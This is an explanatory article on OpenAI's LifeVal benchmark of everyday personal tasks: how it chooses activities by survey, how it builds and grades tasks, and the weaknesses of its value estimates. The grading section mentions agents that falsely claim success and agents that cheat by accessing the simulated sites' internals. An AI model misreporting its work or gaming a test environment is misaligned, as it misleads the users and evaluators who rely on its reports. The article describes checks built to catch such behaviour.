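# LifeVal: how OpenAI's benchmark of everyday tasks chooses, builds and grades its tasks

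## What is LifeVal, and what does it test?

LifeVal is a benchmark of everyday personal tasks that OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI models or follow a company's models over time. LifeVal's 169 items are all tasks from life outside paid work, such as finding childcare, shopping for groceries, managing money and filling in government forms. It tests AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, over many steps to get something done for a person.

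### Testing actions instead of answers

Older benchmarks mostly test answers. MMLU, which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists among the classic academic benchmarks, consists of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects, and grading it requires only the model's reply and the answer key. An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. A model can report that it has submitted an application when the form is only half finished, or it can submit the form with the wrong date of birth and confidently report success. A test of actions therefore needs a place where the model can act and a way to check afterwards what changed there. It also has to handle errands that have several good outcomes, and models that get nine steps right and the tenth wrong.

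Agents did badly at first on earlier tests of this kind. The *LifeVal* paper (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first agents succeeded 14% of the time on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, compared with 78% for people. On OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, the first agents succeeded 12% of the time and people 72%. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of that test.

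Those tests lacked a user with a personal history. *MyPCBench*, a benchmark for personal assistants, makes the same criticism of computer-use tests, which put the model in an impersonal setting even though a real assistant works among somebody's accounts and past records. Tests on the live web have the further problem that they cannot include sites that require a login, which are the ones a personal assistant needs most. *MyPCBench* therefore uses a desktop with 17 simulated web applications, all set up for one fictional character, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. LifeVal also uses simulated sites and accounts, but its personal histories come from real people, who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations in de-identified form. The same people wrote the scoring criteria for their own tasks. Yang and colleagues present this combination as their advance on earlier personalized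 tests such as PersonalWAB and Persona2Web, which relied at least partly on invented user profiles.

### The release

OpenAI announced LifeVal on 2 November in *LifeVal*, a short web page with charts and example tasks. The paper is dated 5 November, and its ten authors all work at OpenAI. The gap between the announcement and the paper caused some confusion.

Until the paper came out, commentators had only the announcement to work from. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, a news item of 3 November on the Chinese site DoNews, pointed out that outsiders did not have the full set of tasks, the scoring code or any margins of error. A day later Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on the Korean forum for users of the PyTorch software, added that the announcement did not explain how OpenAI grades the tasks. That was true of the announcement, but the paper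 then supplied both a grading procedure and confidence intervals. Yang and colleagues announce no public release of the tasks, however, so a rival company or a university still cannot run its own model on them and compare the results.

According to Park, OpenAI said in the announcement that it had already used LifeVal for the past year to track its models and decide what to improve. That is a normal way to use a benchmark, and it probably made the models more useful. But a company that uses a test this way will tend to improve on that test in particular, so some of the gain in LifeVal scores may not carry over to everyday tasks that the test leaves out.

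Two other benchmarks are easy to confuse with LifeVal in a search because their names are similar. LifeEval tests whether a model can help a person in real time with what they are seeing and doing, from a first-person view (gentic.news, *LifeEval*, 2026). LifeSciBench, like LifeVal, comes from OpenAI, but it covers research in the life sciences (OpenAI, *Introducing LifeSciBench*, 2026).

### Why OpenAI wanted another measure

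OpenAI has an enormous record of people's ChatGPT requests, but this doesn't settle how useful its models are at home because, as Yang and colleagues argue, usage figures cover only what people have already thought to ask. Adoption tends to lag behind capability. Someone who tried and failed to get a chatbot to book a doctor's appointment in 2024 may not have tried again, so the absence of that request from the 2026 logs wouldn't show whether the model can now do it. OpenAI made the same point in its 2025 post, noting that the internet and the smartphone each took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use.

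Because its makers choose the tasks, a benchmark can include ones that people don't yet usually give to AI. OpenAI decided which tasks to include mainly by surveying people about what they would pay for help. A drawback is that the survey asked about a perfect assistant, so it recorded what people imagine they would want, whereas usage data record what people did.

LifeVal also fills a second gap, which OpenAI left open on purpose in September 2025 when it published GDPval, a benchmark of professional work named after gross domestic product. OpenAI chose 44 occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work from the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might call for a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared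 the model's work with a human's, without knowing which was which.

Yang and colleagues removed work-related activities from LifeVal because GDPval already covers them. GDPval covers work such as an accountant preparing a client's tax return, while LifeVal covers personal tasks such as filing your own return or looking for a job. Economists call much of this domestic activity "household production", the unpaid and time-consuming work that keeps a home running. The paper's economic case for caring about it rests partly on saving time and partly on improving access. For example, some households that qualify for public benefits never claim them because they don't know the rules or can't face the paperwork, and an assistant that made the paperwork easier could change that.

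GDPval also tests a narrower range of behaviour. The model receives a request and some files, and hands back a finished product in one go. OpenAI listed this as a limitation at the time and said it wanted later versions to be more interactive and richer in context. LifeVal moves in that direction, but for private life instead of office work. The model has to look for some of what it needs and then do things on websites.

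LifeVal scores are not comparable to GDPval percentages. A GDPval result of 50% means that experts judged half of a model's products at least as good as a professional's. LifeVal awards points against a list of criteria, without comparing the model's work to a human's on the same task. A high score means that the model met most of what the list required, but does not show whether a competent friend or a paid assistant would have done better.

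### Five properties

Yang and colleagues claim five properties for the tasks in LifeVal: they are high value, high context, personalized, agentic and objectively gradable.

The tasks are high-value in the sense that they come from the activities people said they would pay most to get help with. These are not the same as the activities that take the most time. Sleep takes up about a third of most people's lives, but a digital assistant can't do it for them. A tax return may take only one weekend a year, but a mistake in it can do far more harm than losing the weekend.

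High-context and personalized tasks make different demands on a model. In a high-context task, the model has to find facts that aren't in the request. Suppose a student wants a timetable for next term. Last term's courses are in a file, the registration deadline is in an email, and the student mentioned a plan to go part-time in a conversation with ChatGPT months ago. In a personalized task, what counts as a good answer depends on the person, even when the model has all the facts. Two families on the same street could rightly choose different kindergartens from the same list, because one family has a parent who works late and the other has no car.

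An agentic task requires the model to do something on a computer, not just give advice. According to Park, one of the published examples involves booking tickets for a performance in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Good advice about what is on could help someone plan an evening out, but they would still have to book the tickets themselves.

The fifth property, objectivity, is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because the right choice of kindergarten, for example, depends on the family. Yang and colleagues address this with the question "What should I have for dinner?" It has no correct answer for a stranger, but knowing what the person likes and has eaten recently leaves a much smaller range of good answers. A grader with the same information can say whether a suggestion falls within that range. The claim to objectivity therefore holds only given the context that comes with the task.

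It also rests on the judgement of one person, the task writer, a paid contributor who decides the criteria. OpenAI required these writers to have done the task several times in their own lives and to have lived with the results for more than a year, because it believed that only such a person knows what turned out well. That is a reasonable basis for trusting a parent about their own child's kindergarten, but other sensible parents might not share all of that parent's criteria. "Objective" here can mean only that different graders, given the same criteria and evidence, should arrive at about the same score.

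### One request from prompt to score

The search for a kindergarten is one of the published examples. A family has moved and needs to choose a suitable kindergarten for a child and enrol them. The stages below follow the procedure in Yang and colleagues, but the family's details are imaginary.

A parent who has been through this writes the request, perhaps only a few sentences long. The parent also writes a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a stated number of points. The criteria might be that the kindergarten opens before half past seven, that the fee fits the budget, and that the enrolment form gives the new address, not the old one. The request comes with personal context: the parent's past conversations with ChatGPT, the short notes ChatGPT keeps about the parent as "memories", and any relevant files, such as the child's vaccination record. If the model needs a fact that it could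 not find there or on the web, the parent supplies it directly.

OpenAI then prepares an environment, a simulated set of websites and accounts where the model can act without affecting a real school. In this case, the environment's starting state might include a message in the inbox from the parent's new employer about working hours. For general searches, the model has a browser tool that works on a stored copy of the web.

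The model then attempts the task. A complete attempt, called a rollout, can last up to eight hours. In that time, the model may search old conversations, read the email, compare kindergartens, and fill in and submit the form before writing a final message to the parent.

A second AI model, the primary grader, then grades the agent's work. It receives the request, the relevant conversations and memories, the rubric, the final message, any files the agent made, and a record of what changed in the environment between start and finish. The record helps the grader catch false claims of success. If the agent says in its final message that the child has a place, but the record shows no submitted form, the grader should give no credit for the enrolment, although the agent can still earn points for finding the right kindergarten. A separate grader checks whether the agent cheated by accessing the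 internal workings of the simulated sites instead of using them as a person would. If it finds that the agent did, the whole rollout scores zero.

Each graded run receives a reward between 0 and 1. OpenAI runs each task more than once, averages the rewards for that task, and then averages across all 169 tasks with equal weight. The percentage in the headlines is this final average multiplied by 100. The score for the kindergarten task was 93.1%, according to the examples 杨 reports from the announcement.

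Park found from the data behind the announcement's main chart that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 80.6% overall, the highest of the five OpenAI models in the chart. That figure is an average score, not the share of tasks the model completed.

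## How did OpenAI decide which activities matter?

LifeVal's headline score counts all 169 tasks equally, so it depends on which activities the tasks come from. OpenAI took a list of activities from records of how people spend their days, asked Americans how much they would pay for help with each one, and planned more tasks for the activities people valued more. Yang and colleagues introduce the benchmark with a figure of $1.7 trillion a year, which also comes from these answers.

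### The list of activities

The list of activities comes mainly from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics records what people do over a full 24 hours. The survey classifies activities at several levels of detail, from "Education" at the top level to taking a class for a degree, certificate or licence at the most detailed. OpenAI combined the survey's sample of 7,700 with 8,782 responses from the Multinational Time Use Study, a database that puts diary surveys from 25 countries into comparable categories. LifeVal's 148 activity categories follow the most detailed level of the American classification, so the international data probably had little influence on how OpenAI defined them.

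OpenAI first merged the list's many kinds of travel into a single category, and did the same for waiting and for watching sports. It also merged near-duplicates, such as medical care given to adults and to children, or managing your own money and somebody else's. It then cut paid work and the leftover categories that the statisticians label "not elsewhere classified". A few of these leftover categories seem to have remained, because the paper's breakdown of values still lists one for homework and one for children's education.

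Yang and colleagues give inconsistent dates for their survey data. They date the American survey to 2024 in their method but say in their limitations that it ends in 2021. They may have confused the main survey with its well-being module, whose 2021 edition they used for a separate check. They also date the multinational data to both 2020 and 2021. These discrepancies make little difference to the list of activities, since categories such as grocery shopping change slowly, but they affect how many newer habits the surveys could have missed.

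Once it had the list of activities, OpenAI needed to know how much each one mattered. For paid work, a convenient measure is the hours people work in an occupation multiplied by their average wage, but nobody earns a wage for tasks like filling in their own tax return.

OpenAI considered weighting the activities by the time people spend on them, but rejected the idea because time is a poor guide to how much an assistant's help is worth. People spend far more time sleeping than doing their tax returns, for example, but an assistant's help is worth more with the tax returns. Choosing health insurance and getting preventive health care also take little time but have large consequences.

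### Asking people what they would pay

OpenAI therefore surveyed people about their willingness to pay, which is the most they said they would have paid over a year for help with an activity. It ran the survey in English and recruited people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income. Each person valued up to 30 randomly selected activities.

OpenAI asked respondents to imagine a "perfect digital superassistant" that knows their preferences and never makes a mistake. It gives perfect advice, such as how to fix a washing machine, and where possible carries out digital tasks, such as filling out a tax return or ordering the takeaway they feel like eating. It can't do physical work, and it buys things with the respondent's money. Respondents thought back over 2025 and stated the most they would have paid in total that year for the assistant's help with the activity, entering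 0 if they would have paid nothing.

The answers depend heavily on the question's assumption of perfection. Someone might pay $200 for a tax return that is certain to be right, but much less for one that is right nine times in ten, because they would still have to check it themselves. The answers are therefore values for a product that doesn't exist. They also don't separate advice from action, so a respondent could include the value of advice they already get from a free chatbot.

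The survey question calls 2025 "last year", so the survey dates from 2026. But according to Park, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had been using LifeVal for the past year. Unless OpenAI was speaking loosely, it must have collected some of the tasks before it had these valuations.

A total of 3,837 people completed the survey. OpenAI kept only the 1,826, fewer than half, who passed all five of its checks, which tested whether they understood what the assistant could do and were paying attention. Strict screening makes sense for a question this unusual, because people who misunderstand the assistant's abilities, for example by thinking it can mow the lawn, will give useless answers. But people who pass comprehension checks may differ from those who fail, perhaps in education or familiarity with technology. Yang and colleagues describe the full sample of over 3,800 as demographically representative,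 but don't report whether the remaining 1,826 matched the population.

OpenAI's announcement gave a different number of respondents from the paper. Park and 杨 both report 3,995, which is 158 more. The larger number might include people who started the survey but didn't finish it, but OpenAI has not explained the difference. OpenAI calculated the valuations from only the 1,826 people it kept, so neither total is the sample size for those. Park also describes several questions about how much people wanted an assistant's help, but the paper gives only the one about money.

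Fewer people than that valued any one activity. If all 1,826 had valued 30 activities each, they would have given 54,780 answers, an average of about 370 for each of the 148 categories. The true average must be lower because the survey also covered activities that OpenAI later dropped.

### Turning the answers into a number of tasks

A few very large answers can distort an average, so OpenAI used a winsorized mean. For each activity, it found the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of answers don't exceed, and lowered every answer above it to that value. It then averaged the answers, including zeros but leaving out missing answers.

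Suppose 21 people say how much they would pay for help with a tax return. Eight say $0, six say $20, four say $50, two say $100 and one says $5,000. The plain average is about $263, almost all of it due to one person. The 95th percentile is the twentieth answer from lowest to highest, which is $100, so OpenAI's method would lower the $5,000 to $100 and give an average of about $30. Leaving out the zeros would raise the average to about $48, but that figure would describe only the people who wanted to pay something.

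The method protects against a single extreme answer, but not against a small group of them. If the two people who said $100 had said $5,000 instead, the 95th percentile would be $5,000, so OpenAI wouldn't lower any answers and the average would be about $730. With a few hundred answers per activity, about 20 people typing large round numbers could have a similar effect.

An average in dollars also gives more weight to people with more money. If a well-paid homeowner would pay $500 for help planning a renovation, and a parent on a low income could spare $20 for help applying for food benefits, the renovation counts 25 times as much. Yet the benefits might matter more to the parent than the renovation does to the homeowner. The paper argues that assistants could help more households claim public benefits, but a dollar average may undervalue that help.

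OpenAI converted the averages into targets for collecting tasks with a simple rule:

number of tasks = 800 × (value of the activity ÷ total value of all activities), rounded down

An activity with 1% of the total value would get eight tasks, and an activity needs at least 0.125% to get one. The averages in the paper's breakdown add up to about $6,360 per person per year, so the threshold is roughly $8 per person per year. After rounding, 148 categories had at least one task, and their targets added up to 702.

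Rounding down removed the other 98 tasks. Some were lost as fractions of a task in the 148 remaining categories, and the rest belonged to activities below the threshold. The remaining categories must hold at least 702/800 of the total value, or about 88%, so the cut-off removed relatively little. But rounding also gave some small categories the same number of tasks despite their different values. A category with 0.13% of the value and one with 0.24% would each get one task.

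If OpenAI had applied the same rule to time instead of money, sleep, which takes up about a third of the day, would have received about 267 of the 800 tasks. A tax return that takes ten hours is about 0.11% of the hours in a year, and would have received none. Whatever its faults, the survey gave OpenAI a far more useful benchmark than dividing the tasks by time would have.

The 702 tasks were a target for collection, and OpenAI eventually tested its models on only 169.

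### What the $1.7 trillion figure means

The paper's breakdown gives a national total of $1,746 billion a year, between 5% and 6% of US GDP. Dividing that by $6,360 per person gives about 275 million people, close to the number of adults in the country. But the same calculation for each area of life gives results ranging from about 255 million people for caring for others to about 300 million for shopping, so OpenAI must have adjusted the figures in a way the paper doesn't explain.

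The amount per person is easier to judge. At $6,360 each, a couple would spend more than $12,700 a year on a digital assistant, not counting the groceries, repairs or courses it arranged. Some wealthy households would gladly pay that, but it is hard to believe that the average household would.

Hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to name larger sums when they don't have to pay, is one reason to expect the figure to be too high. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies that had used the same procedure to measure both what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The median ratio across 83 comparisons was 1.35, lower than the factor of two or three that many economists had believed. Dividing OpenAI's total by 1.35 would leave about $1.3 trillion, and dividing by three would leave about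 $0.6 trillion. Neither figure is a proper correction, because nobody can compare what people say they would pay for a perfect assistant with what they actually pay for one.

Researchers can reduce this bias by warning respondents about it beforehand or by asking how certain they are of their answers. OpenAI's question does neither, but it has the advantage of being direct, since respondents simply name an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies to compare direct questions with indirect methods. Indirect methods overstated what people really pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, according to *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from the Marketing Center, the institute where Schmidt worked. Marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods were more accurate.

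Hypothetical bias affects the choice of tasks only if people exaggerate the value of some activities more than others. If they overstate the value of every activity by the same factor, the national total is too high by that factor, but each activity keeps the same share of the total and the same number of tasks. Uneven exaggeration is quite possible, since most people have a better idea of what tax help costs than of what they would pay for help with a hobby.

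A more serious problem is that OpenAI asked about each activity separately and added up the answers. When people value the parts of something one at a time, the sum often exceeds what they would pay for the whole, an effect known as part-whole bias. Suppose you could spare $1,000 a year for an assistant. You might offer $300 for help with taxes, $300 for home repairs and $300 for your child's schooling, since you could afford any one of them. But after 20 such answers you would have promised $6,000. OpenAI didn't ask respondents to keep to a total budget or to say what they would pay for the assistant as a whole.

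Hoehn and Randall (1999), in *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*, make this argument about public projects. A government that values each project as though it were the only one ignores that all of them draw on the same limited resources and that some can substitute for others. The more projects it considers, the more the sum of these separate values overstates what the projects are worth together. OpenAI's total covers 148 categories, so it is very exposed to this error.

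The categories also overlap. The list has one category for using home repair services and another for phone calls to household service providers, so someone who wants an assistant to find and call a plumber could count the same help twice. Shopping and comparison shopping are separate categories too.

This problem affects the choice of tasks, whereas a uniform exaggeration would not. If OpenAI splits an area of life into three categories, respondents value it three times, so its share of the total will probably be larger than if they had valued it once. Merging all kinds of travel into one category would probably have reduced travel's share. LifeVal's priorities therefore depend partly on how finely American statisticians divided each area of life, and on which divisions OpenAI removed.

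The $1.7 trillion is best read as a sum of separate answers about an imaginary product, not as a forecast of revenue or an estimate of what today's models are worth to people. Multiplying it by a model's LifeVal score wouldn't make sense either, because an application that meets 80% of the criteria may be worth nothing if submitting it is among the criteria the model missed.

### An estimate for the AI tools people already have

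*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, estimates what existing AI tools are worth to Americans. Its total is about a tenth of OpenAI's. The researchers surveyed AI users in July 2025 and March 2026, asking each person whether they would give up all tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need on average.

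In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. Over 12 months and about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in the earlier survey. The researchers call this consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

| | OpenAI's survey | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An imaginary perfect assistant | Existing AI tools |
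| Question | The most you would pay for a year's help | Whether you would give up the tools for a month for a stated sum |
| Uses | One personal activity at a time | All uses together, including paid work |
| People | A sample recruited to match the US population | US adults who use AI |
| Average per person per year | About $6,360 | About $1,494 |
| National total per year | $1,746 billion | $172 billion |

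OpenAI's total is about ten times the Stanford estimate because it assumes about 4.3 times as much value per person and covers about 2.4 times as many people. It covers more people because the Stanford estimate leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI. The difference in value per person is harder to interpret. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the Stanford method should, if anything, produce higher values for the same product. The Stanford figure also includes the benefits of AI at work, which nearly half of the users reported, while LifeVal excludes paid work.

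A perfect assistant should be worth more than the chatbots of early 2026, and may well be worth four times as much. Some of the gap could also come from the way OpenAI asked its question. The Stanford team asked about all the tools at once, which avoids the problem of adding up separate answers. It isn't possible to tell from the two surveys how much of the gap this difference explains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical bias could affect the Stanford estimate too, and that people who answer online surveys may be keener on AI than most. But the true average could be higher than they estimate, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that amount. A few enthusiasts also account for much of the total. The median user would have given up the tools for only about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. If valuations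 of the imaginary assistant are similarly uneven, OpenAI's averages mostly reflect what a minority wants.

### OpenAI's own check

OpenAI compared its ranking of activities with three outside measures: what American households spend, what people in related occupations earn, and how people feel during the activity. Where it could, it matched each activity to a category in each source. For "using legal services", it used household spending on legal fees and the wages of lawyers. The agreement was moderate, with an R² of about 0.4, which means that one measure could account for about 40% of the variation in another.

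Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that willingness to pay is related to the usual measures but distinct from them. They give sensible reasons for the measures to differ. Managing your finances well may matter a great deal over a lifetime even though it costs very little. Wages depend on the labour market as well as on what the work is worth to customers. Household spending mixes goods with services, and people don't always want to pay to be rid of an activity they dislike.

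But you'd also expect a moderate correlation if the survey were noisy. OpenAI could have counted either result in the survey's favor, taking a strong correlation as confirmation of its ranking and a weaker one as a sign that the survey had found something new. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to split the respondents at random into two groups and see whether both produced the same ranking. If they did, the disagreement with spending and wages would be much less likely to be noise.

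OpenAI acknowledges that the time-use surveys may miss newer activities, and that an English-language survey of Americans may miss tasks that are common elsewhere. It also says the valuations depend on how it framed the question and on what respondents imagined an assistant could do. Yang and colleagues concede that the benchmark is based on survey answers rather than long-term behaviour, but they still consider those answers a better guide than the hours people spend on an activity. Their paper doesn't discuss the lack of a common budget or the overlap between categories.

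## Which parts of everyday life are covered?

LifeVal's 148 activity categories range from financial management to playing baseball. Yang and colleagues sort them into 14 broad areas of life and calculate a dollar value for each area by adding up what survey respondents said they would pay for help with its activities. Running a home and caring for other people make up nearly half of the total value.

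| Area of life, as the paper labels it | Some of its activities | Value per year (US$ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | Managing finances, using home repair services, exterior repairs | 505 | 28.9% |
| Caring for and helping others | Home schooling, looking after an adult | 329 | 18.8% |
| Personal care | Buying or selling real estate, health services, banking | 239 | 13.7% |
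| Education | Taking a class, research and homework | 190 | 10.9% |
| Volunteer activities | Computer use, teaching and mentoring, telephone calls | 100 | 5.7% |
| Consumer purchases | Groceries, other shopping, comparison shopping | 81 | 4.6% |
| Socializing, relaxing and leisure | Writing, hobbies, arts and crafts | 77 | 4.4% |
| Telephone calls | Calls to care providers, salespeople and household services | 64 | 3.7% |
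| Professional and personal care services | Job search, job interviews | 47 | 2.7% |
| Government services and civic obligations | Licences, fines and taxes, social services | 46 | 2.6% |
| Sports, exercise and recreation | Weight training, playing baseball | 35 | 2.0% |
| Traveling | Travel, travel as entertainment | 28 | 1.6% |
| Eating and drinking | Eating and drinking | 3 | 0.2% |
| Religious and spiritual activities | Religious education | 2 | 0.1% |
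| Total | | 1,746 | 100% |

### Two misleading labels

The areas come from the American Time Use Survey, but they don't match its official categories. The survey has 17 top-level categories, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS Activity Coding Lexicons and Coding Manuals*. OpenAI seems to have reduced these to 14 by removing paid work, combining household activities with household services, and combining care for people inside and outside the household.

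Two of the resulting labels are misleading. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2024), "Personal Care" includes sleeping, washing and looking after your own health. But the paper's examples of personal care are real estate, health services outside the home, and banking, which the Bureau puts under "Professional & Personal Care Services". OpenAI also has an area with almost that name, but its examples are job search and job interviews, which the Bureau counts as work.

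Most likely, OpenAI removed paid work, kept job hunting, and then put it under the wrong heading. Yang and colleagues name three sample activities for most areas but only two for this area, so those two may be all it contains. If so, the survey's estimate of the value of help with finding a job is $47 billion a year, slightly more than for help with all government services. Legal services and paid childcare, which the Bureau groups with banking, are probably in "Personal care".

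The mix-up doesn't affect the total or the number of tasks OpenAI planned, because OpenAI calculated both from the individual activities. But someone reading the table could easily and wrongly conclude that Americans offered $239 billion a year for help with washing and getting dressed.

### Why volunteering outranks shopping

Help with volunteering is, surprisingly, worth more than help with shopping, probably because the Bureau divides volunteering more finely. Leaving aside waiting, security checks and leftover categories, its lexicon has 17 kinds of volunteering but only five kinds of shopping: groceries, petrol, other food, everything else, and comparison shopping. OpenAI added up separate answers, so having more categories favours volunteering.

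If OpenAI kept all of these activities, help with an average kind of shopping was worth about $53 per person per year, and help with an average kind of volunteering about $23. Household activities and services have 30 entries in the lexicon, which gives an average of about $60. That is only slightly more than the shopping average, although the household total is more than six times the shopping total. These averages are rough because OpenAI dropped the activities that people valued least and the paper doesn't list them all.

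The shares in the table are therefore a reasonable guide to how OpenAI planned to divide its tasks, but they don't reliably show how much people care about each area of life. If the survey had asked one question about shopping and one about volunteering, shopping might well have ranked higher.

### Where familiar tasks fit

In its announcement, OpenAI introduces LifeVal with three examples: finding childcare, managing finances and dealing with government paperwork. None fits neatly into one area. A LifeVal task has a goal, and reaching it can involve several kinds of activity, whereas a time-use diary records what someone was doing at a particular moment.

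An afternoon spent looking for a nursery could involve four of the Bureau's categories: using paid childcare services, planning for your children, activities related to their education, and phone calls to care providers. Personal finances are also split between household activities (managing your money), professional services (banking) and government services (paying taxes).

Shopping is simpler because it has its own area. Meal planning probably belongs with food preparation or household planning, which are both household activities, while buying the ingredients is shopping. The "Eating and drinking" area is worth only $3 billion because it covers eating itself, which an assistant can't do for people.

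Government paperwork falls mainly under "using social services" and "obtaining licenses & paying fines, fees, taxes". The whole government area accounts for 2.6% of the value, which would be about 18 of the 702 tasks OpenAI planned, or about four of the 169 it tested. The benchmark therefore probably includes few tasks that test help with claiming benefits, even though such help is part of the paper's economic case.

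Telephone calls differ from the other categories because people usually make them to get something else done. They are worth $64 billion in the survey, more than government services. But the environments that Yang and colleagues describe consist of websites and accounts, and the paper doesn't mention a telephone. A model could perhaps find the right number, prepare what to say, or avoid the call by booking online.

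### The published examples

OpenAI has made about a dozen of the tasks public, at least in outline. Two concern childcare, and one of these is finding a kindergarten after a move. 杨 explains that the model has to narrow the choice by location, budget, commute and the family's needs, not just list nearby kindergartens.

The other childcare task is about hiring a full-time nanny for a daughter. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), the model has to pick three candidates from a set of CVs who know CPR and first aid, don't smoke, and fit a budget of $25 to $30 an hour. These requirements are much clearer than those for a kindergarten. The main risk is that the model recommends an impressive candidate who fails one of them.

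Two more tasks concern health. In one, a parent has been diagnosed with diabetes and the model has to plan suitable meals. 杨 describes the task more broadly, as a plan for both diet and care. The other comes from someone who was diagnosed with brain cancer 26 years ago and is now changing doctors. The model has to summarize the person's health information and past appointments in a PDF, and list questions to ask at the next visit. The hard part is deciding what a new doctor needs to know from decades of records, because leaving out an old course of treatment could do more harm than clumsy writing.

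Several tasks involve spending money. In one, the model must find a new home that fits the user's budget and requirements. This is probably the house search in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, that Park mentions. In another, the user wants flights from Chicago to Geneva, leaving on 9 March with no more than one stop and using the credit card points in their account. An ordinary flight search could handle the date and number of stops, but the model also has to find out how many points the user has and where they can be used. A more routine task is buying groceries within a budget.

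In the most detailed government task, the model has to complete a user's Texas application for SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. The application depends on facts about the household, such as who lives there and what they earn, so the family could lose its benefits if a model writes fluently but gets the income wrong.

In the volunteering example, the model has to organize a team of local volunteers before a flood arrives. This can include working out who is available and what each person should do.

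The remaining examples come from study and leisure. The model reviews somebody's answers for the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. It also books tickets for a performance in Ann Arbor and helps a user watch a distant game with their grandmother.

OpenAI picked these examples for publication, so they don't show how common each kind of task is in the benchmark. Most involve planning, choosing or paperwork. None is mainly about learning a physical skill, although the survey put a value on help with weight training and exterior repairs. OpenAI did look for tasks from less common household projects by recruiting people who had dealt with mould or set up an accessory dwelling unit, a second small home on the same property.

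### What LifeVal leaves out

The largest omission is paid work, which OpenAI left to GDPval. LifeVal does include looking for a job, which the Bureau groups with work.

LifeVal also leaves out physical help, because the survey asked about a digital assistant. It can still include physical activities, since a model can write a training plan for someone who lifts weights or compare builders' quotes for repairs to the outside of a house. For activities like these, a LifeVal score covers only the advice and the arrangements, which may be a small part of the effort.

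LifeVal also leaves out most of the Bureau's catch-all categories. This matters little, because people couldn't sensibly say what they would pay for help with something as vague as "miscellaneous household activities".

Other activities dropped out because people wouldn't pay enough for help with them. Religion is the clearest case. The area is worth only $9.30 per person per year, and an activity needed about $8 to get one task, so there is room for only one activity, religious education. Attending services and participating in religious practices must have fallen below the threshold. Leaving them out seems reasonable, since few people would want an assistant for them.

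The gap in coverage is more serious for needs outside the United States, and the international time-use data does little to fill it. Eighteen of its 25 countries are in Europe, and China, India, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria are all missing. South Africa is the only African country and Peru the only Latin American one.

The published tasks are also very American. A German family that moves house, for instance, has to register its new address with the local authority, a step with no close equivalent in the US. Park points out that the announcement gives no reason to expect the same scores in Korean or with Korean public services. 凤凰网's headline describes AI taking over the lives of 8 billion people, but the $1.7 trillion beside that number covers only American consumers.

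The surveys may also miss newer needs. The Bureau reviews its activity codes before each year's data collection, but they are much more detailed for some parts of life than for others. The 2024 lexicon has separate codes for competing in rodeos and for watching them, but a single code for all leisure use of computers apart from games. It has no code for cancelling a subscription, recovering a hacked account or sorting thousands of phone photos. A task writer could include such a problem under a broad category like household planning, but respondents weren't asked what help with it would be worth.

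### From 702 planned tasks to 169

The numbers are easy to mix up. 凤凰网, for example, describes the 148 activity categories as tasks.

Yang and colleagues don't explain why they tested only 169 tasks, 24% of the 702 they had planned. Cost may be one reason, because each task needs a writer with the right experience, a simulated environment and at least three rounds of human review. Reviewers may have rejected many tasks. OpenAI may also have kept some for other purposes, since the abstract refers to the final "evaluation sets" in the plural.

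The paper also doesn't report how the 169 tasks divide among the categories or the 14 areas. With so few tasks, OpenAI couldn't both cover every category and keep to the survey's weights. If each of the 148 categories got one task, only 21 would be left for the more valuable categories. Volunteering, with as many as 17 categories, could then make up a tenth of the benchmark despite having less than 6% of the value. If OpenAI instead cut every category's target by the same proportion, it would have kept about one task in four, and many of the smaller categories would have none.

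The review process could have changed the mix further. One of the reviewers had to check that each task was hard enough, so categories where the typical task is easy for a model may have lost more tasks than others. Some categories probably also had fewer qualified writers.

How the tasks are divided among areas matters because every task counts equally in the headline score. Equal weighting would be sensible if the number of tasks in each area followed the survey, since an area worth 29% of the total would then supply about 29% of the score. Without the task counts for each area, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the division follows the survey.

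Suppose a model averages 90% on household tasks and 60% on everything else. It would score about 69% if household tasks make up 29% of the benchmark, as the survey's weights imply, but 64.5% if they make up only 15%. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty without releasing any tasks by publishing the number of tasks in each area and an average score weighted by the survey's values.

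## What does a task contain, and who writes it?

The quality of a LifeVal task depends largely on the person who writes it.

### The task writers

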